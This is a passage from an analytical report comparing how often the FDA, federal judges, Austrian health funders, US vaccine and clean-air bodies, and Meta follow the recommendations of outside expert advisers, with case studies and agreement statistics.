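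The Blenrep decision was more of a compromise. GSK had taken this myeloma drug off the US market after a trial failed to confirm its benefit, and was trying to bring it back in two drug combinations. In July 2025 the FDA asked the committee whether the benefits at the proposed doses outweighed the risks, which include eye damage. The committee voted 5–3 against one combination and 7–1 against the other. GSK had sought approval for patients who had already had at least one treatment. In October the FDA approved only the first combination, and only for patients who had had at least two. The FDA also restricted distribution because of the eye damage. The Jefferies tally reported by BioSpace counts this as one approval against advice, although the FDA followed the 7–1 vote and only partly overrode the 5–3 vote.

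Camizestrant, AstraZeneca's breast cancer pill, is the most recent case. Doctors usually change a patient's treatment when scans show the cancer is growing. In AstraZeneca's trial, they switched patients to camizestrant earlier, when a blood test found tumour DNA with a mutation that causes resistance. Patients who switched went a median of 16 months before their disease worsened or they died, compared with 9.2 months for those who stayed on their old treatment.

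On 30 April 2026, the FDA asked the committee whether this was a clinically meaningful benefit, and the members voted 6–3 that it was not. BioSpace's *AstraZeneca’s breast cancer pill hit with review delay after negative adcomm vote* gives their reasons. Stanley Lipkowitz of the National Cancer Institute would have voted yes if patients had lived longer, and he worried that other companies would copy the trial's design without showing that early switching helps. The patient representative, Natalie Compagni Portis, wondered whether "we are exploiting the hope of women with metastatic breast cancer". Several members also thought the comparison was unfair because few patients in the other group later received a drug of the same class.

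AstraZeneca then submitted more analyses of tumour DNA at the FDA's request, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA approves AstraZeneca’s Etcamah, opening ctDNA-guided treatment paradigm in breast cancer*. After eight weeks, tumour DNA in the blood had fallen by 99% in the camizestrant group and risen by 64% in the other group. An exploratory analysis also found that patients whose tumour DNA fell lived longer, but this is weak evidence that the drug prolongs life, because those patients may have had less aggressive cancers to begin with.

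The FDA granted accelerated approval on 4 September. In its announcement, the FDA (2026) acknowledged that it was "not yet confirmed" whether switching early brings a clinically meaningful benefit, and required further studies. It therefore saw the evidence much as its committee had, but approved the drug under a standard that allows for that uncertainty. pharmaphorum's *FDA overrides adcomm and approves AZ's oral SERD* notes that regulators in Europe, Canada and Japan had also approved it.

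Camizestrant has since missed the main goal of another large trial, SERENA-4, according to Insider Monkey's *AstraZeneca’s Oncology Engine Faces a Key Test After Camizestrant Miss*. The failure is discouraging, but that trial tested the drug as an initial treatment, so it doesn't settle whether switching early helps.

### Refusals after a positive vote

Volanesorsen treats familial chylomicronaemia syndrome, a rare inherited disorder in which fat builds up in the blood and can cause dangerous inflammation of the pancreas. In May 2018 a committee voted 12–8 that the evidence supported approval. The drug had lowered blood fats by about three-quarters in its main trial but also caused sharp falls in platelets, which can lead to severe bleeding. The FDA refused it that August and has never approved it. The agency did not publish its refusal letters at the time, though its reviewers had stressed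 the platelet risk before the vote.

European regulators accepted the same trade-off in 2019, with conditions that included regular platelet tests. The FDA did not approve a drug for the disease until December 2024, when it approved a successor from the same developer. The refusal spared some patients a risk of bleeding but left others without treatment for six years, and no inquiry has examined which effect mattered more.

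Even less is public about the 2025 refusal of SI-6603, Seikagaku's injection for leg pain caused by a slipped disc. The Jefferies tally gives no reason for it, so it is unclear whether the refusal was an override.

### Two decisions that matched the vote

In July 2026 the FDA took two therapies that it had already rejected to the same committee on consecutive days. One was Replimune's RP1, an engineered virus that doctors inject into melanoma tumours. The FDA asked whether the results of a trial without a comparison group could be evaluated and were clinically meaningful. The committee voted yes, 10–3 (Carey, *Replimune’s RP-1 for melanoma wins over FDA adcom*). The FDA (2026) granted accelerated approval on 6 August, a week after the vote.

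This case is among the better evidence that advice can change a decision, because the FDA had already rejected the drug twice and its scientists still had concerns when the committee met. Gardner (2026), in *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*, credits physicians, patients and the advisers with persuading the FDA to reconsider. But the FDA's leadership had changed since the first rejection, and officials who convene a committee on a drug the agency has rejected twice may already be looking for a reason to approve it. Results from a larger trial should be available in late 2027.

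By contrast, the FDA followed its advisers when it blocked deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne. The committee had voted 9–3 that there was not substantial evidence that it works against heart disease. pharmaphorum's *FDA follows experts' advice and blocks Capricor DMD therapy* (2026) reports that members were troubled by changes in how the company measured results. It had replaced direct changes in the heart's pumping capacity with a ranking of patients, and scores on a 42-point test of arm function with percentage changes.

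Pasculli (2026) reported in *FDA Extends Deramiocel Review for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy After HOPE-3 Amendment* that Capricor then submitted 24 months of follow-up data and the FDA extended its review to 22 November. 范 (2026) reported in *裘馨氏症細胞療法 FDA拒准上市* that the company also changed the proposed use from heart disease to impaired arm function. The FDA rejected the application on 20 November, judging the evidence insufficient even with the new data, collected while patients and researchers knew who was receiving the therapy.

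The agency also alleged "serious data integrity violations", including breaches of blinding and late changes to the statistical plan. Wu (2026), in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*, calls the statement unusual. Capricor stands by its data. Its chief executive, Linda Marbán, has criticised the FDA for describing a regulatory letter that the company says it never received (Corbit, 2026, *A Letter That Never Arrived*).

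The FDA's refusal matches the committee's vote, but the committee had voted on a different use of the therapy. If the FDA believed the data were unreliable beyond repair, it would presumably have refused the therapy even if the committee had voted 9–3 in favour.

### Overrides and new evidence

The table sorts the eight departures by what had changed between the vote and the decision. Votes for the product come first.

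| Product | Vote | FDA's action | New since the vote | Kind of departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab | 0–10, 1 uncertain | Approved after 7 months | A different legal standard | Override |
| Zusduri | 4–5 | Approved after 3 weeks | No new trial | Override |
| Blenrep | 3–5 and 1–7 | Approved one combination after 3 months | A narrower use | Partial override |
| Volanesorsen | 12–8 | Refused after 3 months | Nothing public | Probable override |
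| Eteplirsen | 5–8 on dystrophin | Approved after 5 months | Dystrophin levels from another trial | New evidence, disputed |
| Selinexor | 5–8 (8 to wait) | Approved after 4 months | Confidential early trial data | New evidence, incomplete |
| Camizestrant | 3–6 | Approved after 4 months | More analyses of the same trial | New evidence, but not on the main objection |
| SI-6603 | Positive | Refused | Unknown | Unclear |

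In practice, an override is hard to separate from a departure on new evidence, because regulators and companies keep exchanging data after a meeting and something is nearly always new. A more useful test is whether the new material addressed the members' objection. The early data on selinexor came from the trial the committee had wanted to see. For camizestrant, Lipkowitz had asked for evidence that patients live longer, which the tumour DNA results did not provide, so that decision is close to an override.

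Four of the six approvals in the table were accelerated approvals. This route doesn't require proof of benefit, so the FDA can agree with a committee that the evidence falls short of proof and still approve the drug. Approvals against a committee's advice would be easier to interpret if the FDA asked members whether a drug meets the standard for accelerated approval, as well as whether it works.

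### What an override cost the agency

Three advisers resigned over the FDA's approval of aducanumab, and the agency faced years of official scrutiny. The Federation of American Scientists says the public came to see the agency as biased towards approval. But neither inquiry could undo the decision, and the inspector general's recommendations were themselves non-binding. According to BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025), the FDA agreed to keep better records of its dealings with companies but refused to set criteria that would send more applications to its internal council on accelerated approval.

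The other departures seem to have caused much less trouble for the agency. Selinexor drew criticism from haematologists, and eteplirsen brought a formal dispute among officials, but neither led to anything on the scale of the aducanumab investigations at the time. Aducanumab was unusual in having no votes in its favour, a high price and more than six million Americans with the disease. In every other case with a known count, two members changing sides would have altered the result on at least one question, and officials could point to experts who agreed with them.

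### Why famous cases mislead about frequency

These cases show that the FDA can depart from a committee's advice by applying a different legal standard, consulting data the committee lacked, approving a narrower use, or weighing the same evidence differently. They do not show how often each happens, because they are not a representative sample. The FDA went against its advisers on eight of the ten products described here, compared with 12% to 28% of votes in the multi-year counts. Six of those eight decisions were approvals, whereas two-thirds of the departures in the 3D Communications count were refusals.

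Approvals against advice attract attention because patients take the drug, insurers pay for it and the FDA publishes its reviews. When the FDA refuses a drug, as it did SI-6603, there is little to investigate. Hindsight also skews which approvals people remember. They remember aducanumab, which failed commercially, better than selinexor, which later succeeded in a larger trial.

Even the inspector general's figure of three troubling approvals in 24 can't be read as a rate, because not all the drugs were chosen at random. According to AJMC, investigators picked ten because people they interviewed had raised concerns, and drew the other 14 at random from the 278 accelerated approvals up to 2021. If all three troubling cases were among the ten, the random group contained none, but the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. Classifying the reasons for every departure in a complete count,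 such as the 36 that Daval and colleagues found, would give a better estimate.

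## How often other public bodies follow expert advice

Outside the FDA, there are few sound counts of how often officials follow non-binding advice. The largest covers US federal judges, who since 2005 have been free to disregard the sentencing guidelines that once bound them. A much smaller one covers Austrian health officials who decide which hospital treatments to fund. Nobody appears to have published a usable count for European drug approvals, US vaccine recommendations or US air-quality limits, so the comparison table below omits them. Individual cases from those systems still help to show when officials follow advice.

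### Sentencing guidelines before and after Booker

Congress set up the US Sentencing Commission in 1984 to make federal sentences more uniform, and it published its first guidelines three years later. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) calls the guidelines the "starting point and anchor" for every federal sentence. A judge scores the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal record, and a grid converts the two scores into a range in months. For a defendant with little or no record, an offence at level 20 gives a range of 33 to 41 months.

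Until 2005 judges had to stay within the range unless the case had some unusual feature. The Supreme Court ended this requirement in *United States v. Booker* on 12 January 2005. It held that binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because they forced judges to lengthen sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The Court therefore made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate and consider the range, but they may choose a sentence outside it.

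*Booker* changed the legal force of the advice and left its content almost untouched. Nothing similar has happened at the FDA.

According to the Commission, about 72% of sentences fell within the range from October 2003 to June 2004, and about 62% did in the first year after *Booker*. This ten-point fall probably exaggerates the ruling's effect, because Congress had recently pushed the share up with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which restricted the grounds for leaving the range and required appeal courts to review such sentences more strictly. In fiscal year 2001, before that law, the share was about 64%, so judges at first followed the advisory guidelines almost as often as they had followed the binding ones four years earlier.

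The share kept falling after two more rulings in December 2007. *Gall* required appeals courts to defer to a judge's choice of sentence even when it was well outside the range. *Kimbrough* allowed judges to reject the guideline for crack cocaine because they disagreed with the policy behind it. By fiscal year 2011 about 55% of sentences were within the range, and by 2016 about 49%. These long-term comparisons are approximate because the U.S. Sentencing Commission changed some of its methods in fiscal year 2018.

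Judges also came to differ more from one another. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Booker Report 2012* (2012) measured how often each judge went below the range without the prosecution's support. Within most districts, these rates varied least among judges under the PROTECT Act and most after *Gall*. The average size of the reductions varied widely in every period, but neither the legislation nor the Supreme Court's rulings appeared to affect it. Making the guidelines advisory seems to have changed how often judges left the range more than how far outside it they went.

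#### Two ways to count agreement

A sentence outside the range can still follow the guidelines. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's manual allows a lower sentence when a defendant helps prosecutors with another case, or pleads guilty quickly in a district with an early-plea programme. Lawyers call these reductions "departures", although the judge is applying the Commission's own rules. In a "variance", the judge sets the guidelines aside and relies on the general sentencing statute. The Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* gives the share of sentences in each category for the past decade.

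| Fiscal year | Within the range | Outside it, under the manual's rules | Variances |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 48.6% | 25.9% | 25.5% |
| 2019 | 51.4% | 23.6% | 25.0% |
| 2022 | 41.9% | 25.9% | 32.2% |
| 2025 | 51.5% | 17.4% | 31.2% |

The share of sentences within the guideline range rose by almost ten percentage points between 2022 and 2025, mostly because of a drop in reductions under the manual's own rules, especially those for quick guilty pleas. Variances fell by only one point, so little of the rise reflects a return to the guidelines. Over the whole decade, the share within the range and the share of variances both went up, so whether adherence increased depends on the measure.

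Variances are the better measure of disagreement with the Commission, but they overstate how often a judge acts alone. Of the 20,577 variances in 2025, prosecutors had proposed or agreed to 6,338. In another 11,349, judges went below the guideline range without the prosecution's backing, and in 2,890 they went above it.

The national figure also depends heavily on which cases reach the courts. Immigration offences made up 38% of the 66,036 sentences in 2025, and 70% of immigration sentences fell within the range, compared with 40% of sentences for all other offences. If immigration cases had been a quarter of the total and the rates in each group had stayed the same, the national share would have been about 48%.

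Judges left the guidelines more often for some crimes than for others, granting variances in 57% of child pornography cases, 43% of drug trafficking cases and 14% of immigration cases. Districts differed just as much. In the Northern District of California, 12% of sentences were within the range and 72% were variances. In the Western District of Texas, which handled 15% of the country's cases, 76% were within the range. Caseloads explain some of this, and a low share within the range does not always mean that judges reject the advice. In the Southern District of California, only 27% of sentences were within the range because almost half of defendants received the reduction for a quick plea, and only 10% of sentences were variances.

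These are the last full-year figures under the old procedure. According to the National Law Review, amendments in November 2025 removed the step at which judges considered departures under the manual. Judges now calculate the range and then go straight to the factors in the statute, so some sentences will have to be classified differently in future counts.

#### Why judges are a partial parallel

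The Sentencing Commission writes general rules without seeing the defendant, and a judge applies them years later to a case that may have features nobody foresaw. An FDA committee, by contrast, examines the particular drug the agency must decide on. Many variances are therefore closer to decisions based on new evidence than to overrides of expert advice.

Agreement is also defined differently, because an FDA decision must match a majority vote, while a judge's sentence can fall anywhere within the guideline range. Cohen's kappa, which corrects the FDA's figures for chance agreement, can't be calculated from the sentencing figures.

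The guidelines also still have some legal force. In *Rita v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court allowed appeal courts to presume that a sentence within the guideline range is reasonable, so a judge who follows the guidelines is safer from reversal. The FDA gets no such formal presumption when it follows a committee.

Finally, the parties influence the sentence before the judge decides it. Prosecutors choose the charges, negotiate pleas and ask for many of the lower sentences. A drug company can amend its application, but it doesn't bargain with the advisory committee over what to recommend.

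### Panels that advise on paying for treatment

Many countries ask experts to assess a treatment before the public health system agrees to pay for it, a process called health technology assessment. The clearest count of how often decision-makers follow this advice comes from Austria. Public hospitals there can propose new services, often based on costly devices, for a national catalogue of about 2,000. The Austrian Institute for Health Technology Assessment reviews the evidence on the most important proposals and recommends adoption, adoption with restrictions, preliminary rejection or outright rejection. A committee coordinated by the health ministry then updates the catalogue each year.

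*Reimbursement decisions for medical services in Austria* (Goetz, Panteli and colleagues, 2022) compared 118 recommendations from 2008 to 2020 with the committee's decisions. It counted a decision as positive even if the funding came with restrictions, and as negative if it only gave hospitals a code for recording the service.

| | Funded | Not funded | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive recommendation | 18 | 7 | 25 |
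| Negative recommendation | 4 | 89 | 93 |
| Total | 22 | 96 | 118 |

The decisions matched 107 of the 118 recommendations, or 91%. But most of the recommendations were negative, and a committee that refused everything would have matched 79% of them. Chance alone would produce 68% agreement between two bodies that favoured funding as rarely as these did, so kappa is:

(0.907 − 0.681) / (1 − 0.681) = 0.71

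The figure for the FDA's decisions on new drugs was 0.68. The Austrian figure is based on only 118 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.87, so there is no good evidence that Austrian officials follow their advisers more closely than the FDA does.

The Austrian officials who departed from the advice were more often stricter than more generous. They followed 96% of the negative recommendations but only 72% of the positive ones. Three committee members told Goetz and colleagues that, besides the advice, decisions had depended on factors including whether hospitals could provide the service to a good standard, whether the proposal met the formal criteria, what other countries had decided, and the COVID-19 pandemic. Cost seemed to play only a small part. Three people can't explain every departure, and the study came partly from the institute whose advice it examined.

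Agreement was even higher in some countries that assessed cancer drugs for rare diseases. *Health technology assessment and reimbursement policy for oncology orphan drugs* covered 36 such drugs across Central and Eastern Europe. The payment decision matched the recommendation for all 17 drugs that had both in Hungary, and for all eight in Latvia. The study also reports perfect agreement in Slovakia, based on ten drugs. Its confidence interval for kappa is 1 to 1 in each of these countries, but only because the samples contained no mismatches. Seventeen matches out of 17 are consistent with a true agreement rate as low as about 80%, and eight out of eight with one as low as 63%. Three perfect scores among at least ten countries are also a poor guide to the region, so the comparison below excludes them.

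Price can lead a decision-maker to depart from expert advice even when nobody disputes the science. In the Netherlands, the health minister decides whether to pay for a drug, usually after officials have negotiated with the manufacturer. *The role of budget impact and its relationship with cost-effectiveness* describes the refusals of Libmeldy, a gene therapy, and Trodelvy, a cancer drug. In both cases the minister said the company had "failed to meet the conditions" set in the negotiations, which included a lower price. If the experts had recommended paying for a drug only at a lower price, a refusal after failed talks would follow their advice, although a simple tally might count the refusal as a departure.

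In some systems, outsiders cannot count how often decision-makers follow expert advice. According to *Health technology assessment of medicinal products in Greece*, the Greek committee that assesses medicines sends its recommendation to the health minister, who makes the final decision. The government tells the company what the committee recommended but does not publish the report, because of unresolved legal questions about commercial confidentiality.

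### The counts side by side

The FDA row uses the count by Daval and colleagues, and the sentencing rows apply two definitions of agreement to the same cases.

| Adviser | Decision-maker | What the decision-maker must make public | Period | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| FDA advisory committees | FDA | Review documents for new drugs it approves, but no reply to the committee | 2010–2021 | 262 of 298 (88%) |
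| Austrian health technology institute | Committee coordinated by the health ministry | The updated catalogue | 2008–2020 | 107 of 118 (91%) |
| US Sentencing Commission, sentences within the range | Federal judges | Reasons, stated in open court | Fiscal year 2025 | 33,979 of 66,036 (51%) |
| US Sentencing Commission, all sentences under its manual | Federal judges | Reasons, stated in open court | Fiscal year 2025 | 45,459 of 66,036 (69%) |

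### Systems known only from cases

#### European drug approvals

For most innovative medicines in the European Union, a scientific committee of the European Medicines Agency advises and the European Commission makes the legal decision. According to EUPATI's guide for patients, *EU Regulatory procedures for a marketing authorisation (MA)*, the committee has up to 210 days to give its opinion, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. The Commission then has 67 days to decide. The agency publishes a summary of each positive opinion on the Friday after the committee's meeting, so outsiders learn the advice before the decision.

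This committee does much of the work that the FDA's own staff do in the United States, and the Commission relies on its evaluation. One would therefore expect the Commission to depart from the committee's advice less often than the FDA departs from its advisory committees' advice.

The European Commission has gone against scientific advice on a drug approval at least once. Citeline's *European Commission defends non-approval of orphan drug* reports that the Commission declined to approve a French company's drug for a rare disease, although the scientific committee and a second committee, made up of representatives of the member states, had both supported it. One case is not enough to calculate a rate, but the opinions and decisions are public, so a researcher could count the other cases.

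#### Vaccine advice before and after 2025

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends who in the United States should get which vaccines. It has operated under the Federal Advisory Committee Act since 1972. Its recommendations become official only if the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopts them.

CDC directors seem to have followed ACIP's advice almost every time before 2025. In September 2021 the committee voted 9–6 against offering COVID-19 boosters to people whose jobs put them at higher risk, such as health workers. Rochelle Walensky, then the director, allowed the boosters anyway, after listening to both ACIP and an FDA committee. A CDC spokeswoman told Healio's *In scientific close call, CDC director adds booster recommendation for HCWs* (2021) that she believed this was only the second such disagreement. The first was in 2003,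 when the director considered offering the smallpox vaccine to health workers more broadly. An official's recollection is weak evidence, and nobody has compared those two cases with the total number of recommendations.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, removed all 17 ACIP members in 2025 and chose their replacements. On 5 December the new committee voted 8–3 that parents should decide individually whether to give newborns the hepatitis B vaccine if the mother tests negative for the virus (CDC's *ACIP Recommends Individual-Based Decision-Making for Hepatitis B Vaccine for Infants* (2025)). The CDC adopted this recommendation 11 days later, while a further one on the same vaccine was still under review (American Hospital Association, 2025). In mid-2025, when the CDC had no director, Kennedy adopted two ACIP recommendations in the director's place (BioWorld's *Kennedy adopts two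 ACIP vaccine recommendations* (2025)).

In September 2025 the new members split 6–6 on whether to urge states to require a prescription for COVID-19 vaccines, and the chair's vote defeated the proposal (CIDRAP's *CDC advisers weaken COVID vaccine recommendations but stop short of requiring prescriptions*). But Kennedy had chosen these members, so even if the proposal had passed and been adopted, that would be little evidence of how far health officials follow independent advice.

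On 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, found that Kennedy had broken the Advisory Committee Act's requirement of balance and had appointed "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy blocked 13 of the appointees and set aside votes by the new committee, including the one on hepatitis B. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the government appealed only against the block on appointments. The government's lawyer argued in October that ACIP could not meet because a court might block any new members too. Chief Judge David Barron, one of the three judges on the appeal, said it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address".

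ACIP did not meet between the March order and the October hearing. Stobbe (2026), in *CDC vaccine recommendations are at a standstill*, wrote in September that decision-making had "ground to a halt". After the court setback, President Donald Trump did not wait for the committee and signed an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*.

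#### Clean air standards

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the amounts of certain pollutants in outdoor air and must review the limits every five years. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee also reviews them and recommends changes. When EPA proposes a limit, it must set out the committee's recommendations and explain any "important" difference from them, according to a federal appeals court's summary of the law in *Mississippi v. EPA* (D.C. Circuit, 2013). This is one of the few American arrangements close to comply or explain.

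EPA has still gone against the committee on major decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science* describes two. In 2006 the committee stated unanimously that EPA's new limits on fine particles did not protect health with an adequate margin of safety. It also found no scientific case for keeping the existing ozone limit and recommended a much stricter limit of 0.060 to 0.070 parts per million. In 2008 EPA chose 0.075, which was tighter than the old limit but outside the recommended range. The appeals court upheld that limit in *Mississippi v. EPA*, so an agency can go against the committee and win in court if it explains its decision well enough.

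The ozone decision also shows why it would be hard to count how often EPA follows the committee's advice. EPA moved in the direction the committee wanted but stopped short of its recommendation, so a researcher could reasonably record the decision as either agreement or departure. There are also few such decisions to count, since EPA sets these limits for only six pollutants.

Agreement can be just as hard to interpret. In 2020 EPA proposed to keep its limit on fine particles, and the Environmental Protection Network (2020) and other campaign groups objected that the agency was relying on "fringe scientific arguments" from an "understaffed" committee. These groups wanted a stricter limit, so they are not neutral. But if they were right about the committee, EPA's agreement with it would be weak evidence that the agency was following the best available science.

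### What goes with high agreement

The three systems counted here are too few, and differ in too many ways, to separate the effects of their individual features. The cases and the changes within each system are more informative than the ranking in the table.

Requiring decision-makers to give reasons doesn't guarantee that they will follow advice. Judges must explain every sentence they impose, but they still set aside the sentencing guidelines in 31% of cases. EPA must explain important differences from its advisers, but it rejected their advice on particles and ozone within two years. The FDA doesn't have to reply to its committees, yet its decisions match most of their votes. However, Congress may require reasons where it expects officials to resist the advice, and agreement might be even lower without that requirement.

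The duty to give reasons may have more effect when someone with power reviews them. The share of sentences within the range rose from about 64% in 2001 to about 72% after the PROTECT Act required appeal courts to review sentences outside it more strictly. The share fell after *Booker*, and kept falling after *Gall* required the same courts to be more deferential. This fits the idea that judges follow advice more closely when they expect review, but the PROTECT Act also narrowed the permitted grounds for leaving the range, so stricter review can't explain the whole rise.

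Decision-makers seem to follow expert advice more often when the question is narrow and technical. The Austrian institute assesses whether a treatment works and is safe, and its recommendation covers most of what the committee needs to know. The clean air committee has to judge what margin of safety is adequate, which depends partly on how much risk people should accept. Evidence alone can't settle the right prison term for drug trafficking, and judges grant variances for that crime three times as often as for immigration offences. The pattern is suggestive, but the Austrian kappa isn't higher than the FDA's by more than the margin of error.

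Shared interests probably matter too, but outsiders rarely observe them separately from agreement. The Austrian institute and the ministry both have reason to keep unproven services out of the catalogue. EPA's leaders answer to a President and hear from industries that would pay for tighter limits, while the scientists on the committee have no such responsibility. Inferring shared interests from a high agreement rate and then using them to explain that rate would be circular, so a fair test would need an independent measure, such as who bears the cost when the decision-maker follows the advice.

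Control over appointments has the clearest effect in principle, because a decision-maker who can replace the advisers never has to overrule them. The vaccine committee had outside experts and formal votes both before and after 2025, and the health secretary had the power to appoint its members throughout, but Kennedy used that power differently. Federal judges, by contrast, can only recommend candidates for some of the seats on the Sentencing Commission. The President appoints its members with the Senate's consent. Judges have the lowest agreement rate in the table.

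## How companies respond to outside advice about their own products

When a company follows outside advice about its own product, it usually bears the cost itself, unlike a judge who follows the sentencing guidelines. Three groups regularly advise companies in this position: the committees that monitor clinical trials, the Oversight Board that reviews decisions by the social media company Meta, and the investigators who recommend safety measures after transport accidents. Of the three, the Oversight Board has the most detailed recent count of how often its advice is followed. By August 2025, Meta had refused or sidestepped 23% of the Board's recommendations, but the Board could verify that Meta had fully or partly carried out only 34%.

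### Data monitoring committees

A large clinical trial can run for years, and its early results may show that the drug is harming patients or that it clearly works. The sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, should not see those results, because staff who knew them might run the trial differently. Instead, a small group of outside experts called a data monitoring committee compares the treatment groups at intervals and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial.

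The FDA's *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors* traces data monitoring committees to a recommendation made to the National Heart Institute, a US government research body. They were recommended because someone had to check the interim data to protect patients, and people closely involved in a trial might not judge its results objectively. Drug and device companies were slow to adopt the committees for their own trials.

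The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI) recommends that the sponsor and the committee agree on a charter before the first patient enrols. The committee should include clinicians who know the disease and statisticians who know how to monitor trials. It should have access to all the data by treatment group from the start and be able to ask for extra analyses.

The two sides also usually agree in advance on how strong the evidence must be to stop early, because checking the data repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If a drug does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of suggesting an effect. With five such tests, evenly spaced as the data accumulate, the chance that at least one suggests an effect is about 14%. Committees therefore often apply a much stricter threshold to early results than to late ones.

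After each review, the committee sends the sponsor its recommendation with as little detail as possible, since the details could reveal how the drug is doing. The sponsor must then decide without seeing the results its advisers saw, whereas the FDA has at least as much data as its advisory committees. A sponsor that doubts the advice can ask to see the results, but doing so may compromise the trial. *Preserving Trial Integrity After Receiving an Unanticipated IDMC Recommendation*, published by Cytel, which sells statistical services to sponsors, warns that even discussing the recommendation can disclose more than the sponsor needs to know.

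#### Why a sponsor would comply

The committee cannot stop a trial itself. But according to Cytel, if it cannot settle a disagreement with the sponsor, it may see no choice but to contact the ethics committee, which can suspend the trial at the hospitals it oversees. A sponsor that continued after a warning of harm would also risk lawsuits from injured patients, and would have to defend its conduct to the FDA when it applied for approval.

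These pressures are strongest when the committee has found harm. If it advises stopping because the drug seems unlikely to work, continuing mainly wastes money and patients' time, so the sponsor can more easily refuse. Stopping early can also be costly, as Biogen found with its aducanumab trials.

No published survey appears to show how often sponsors follow their monitoring committees, and a clear case of a company refusing to stop a trial is hard to document, because the advice normally stays confidential while the trial is running. A dispute about how a company presented its results did become public in March 2021. AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a US trial, and the monitoring committee objected that the company may have used outdated data. The federal institute that had set up the committee published the objection within a day, and AstraZeneca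 issued an updated figure of 76% later that week. This dispute is little evidence of whether sponsors obey advice to stop a trial, but it suggests that a committee has more leverage when it can report to someone other than the company.

Even a complete count could mislead, because most of the advice is probably to carry on. Suppose that committees held 100 reviews and advised sponsors to continue after 95 of them and to stop after five. If the sponsors continued all 95 times but refused to stop in two of the other five cases, they would have followed 98% of the advice while rejecting 40% of the advice that was hard to follow.

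### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In 2020 it set up the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts, to review its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on an individual post. It can decline the Board's recommendations on its rules and systems, but it has to respond to each one publicly within 60 days. In September 2026, for example, the Board told Meta to take two deepfakes off Facebook, one of a local politician in Scotland and one of a Muslim campaigner. It also issued nine recommendations, according to Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*.

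Meta's duty to respond resembles a "comply or explain" rule, except that Meta can delay the choice by promising to assess whether a recommendation is feasible.

The Oversight Board's five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, reports that Meta has honoured the Board's rulings on posts and its own duty to respond. Because the Board gives Meta both binding and non-binding advice, it offers a rare chance to compare the two. The comparison is not a fair test of what binding force adds, however, because restoring a post takes Meta almost no work, while changing how it moderates billions of posts can take several teams and several years.

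#### The Board's count

Until 2021 the Board noted only whether Meta had agreed to each recommendation. It then hired staff to check what the company had done. *Burden of Proof*, by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, describes the method, which requires Meta to provide evidence. A recommendation counts as implemented only if Meta has published information that lets the Board confirm the implementation. It counts as partly implemented if Meta has proved that it carried out a central component, even if the company left out something important.

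The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the position on 18 August 2025.

| Status, as judged by the Board | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Implemented, with published proof | 60 | 19% |
| Partly implemented, with published proof | 47 | 15% |
| In progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports it as done or as existing practice, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Declined | 46 | 15% |
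| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% |
| Total | 315 | 100% |

The Board had made 317 recommendations by then, two more than the table covers. The annual report's headline figure is that 74% were implemented, in progress or, by Meta's account, already part of its work, though the matching rows of the table add up to 77%. By December, a similar figure had become the five-year review's claim that Meta "has implemented 75%" of the recommendations. That is more than double the share the Board had been able to verify in August, and it is hard to see how Meta could have closed the gap in four months. A high figure benefits both of them, since it makes the Board look influential and Meta look responsive.

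These figures exclude recommendations still in progress, which would complicate comparisons over time. In December 2023, Shiffman and colleagues found that Meta had fully or partly implemented 41% of recommendations, with proof. By August 2025 the share was 47% (107 of 226). Over the same period, the share that Meta reported without proof as done or as existing practice fell from 29% to 21%, while the share it declined, omitted or reframed stayed around 30%. The improvement therefore seems to have come from Meta supplying more evidence, or doing more of what it had agreed to do, rather than refusing less often.

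#### Two meanings of "implemented"

Meta keeps its own tally and uses looser definitions. On its page of Oversight Board recommendations, "implementing in part" means Meta agrees with a recommendation's overall aim and has done, or will do, related work. "Complete" means Meta has finished what it promised in its response, which may be much less than the Board asked for.

In an appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta gave updates under 89 headings and marked 21 of them complete. One recommendation concerned the Content Library, a tool for studying public posts that replaced CrowdTangle. The Board wanted Meta to survey researchers, civil society groups and journalists, and to find that at least 75% believed they could reasonably continue their work with the new tool. Meta described improvements and user feedback, reported no survey result, and marked the recommendation complete.

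The Board had also asked Meta to give former CrowdTangle users access to the Content Library within three weeks of applying, and to prove it with a full list of those users and their waiting times. Meta declined to share the list on privacy grounds and marked this recommendation complete too. Two more recommendations in the same group, on health misinformation, had explicit tests, and Meta's update does not show that it met them. Meta labelled all four "implementing in part", so it did not claim to have done everything, but a reader who saw only the word "complete" would be misled.

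Some of the disagreement is about what the Board meant. In an early case, the Board asked for a report on how Meta had enforced its rules in general during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Meta instead described its efforts against COVID-19 misinformation. Shiffman and colleagues accept part of the blame for such misunderstandings, because early recommendations often combined several requests and set no measure of success. The Board now makes one request at a time and includes a measure of success with most recommendations. These changes closely resemble Daval and Kesselheim's "confirmable" questions for FDA committees, and they make evasion easier to spot.

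#### Easy and hard recommendations

Meta more readily proves changes to its published rules than changes to how it enforces them. Shiffman and colleagues sorted the recommendations by type.

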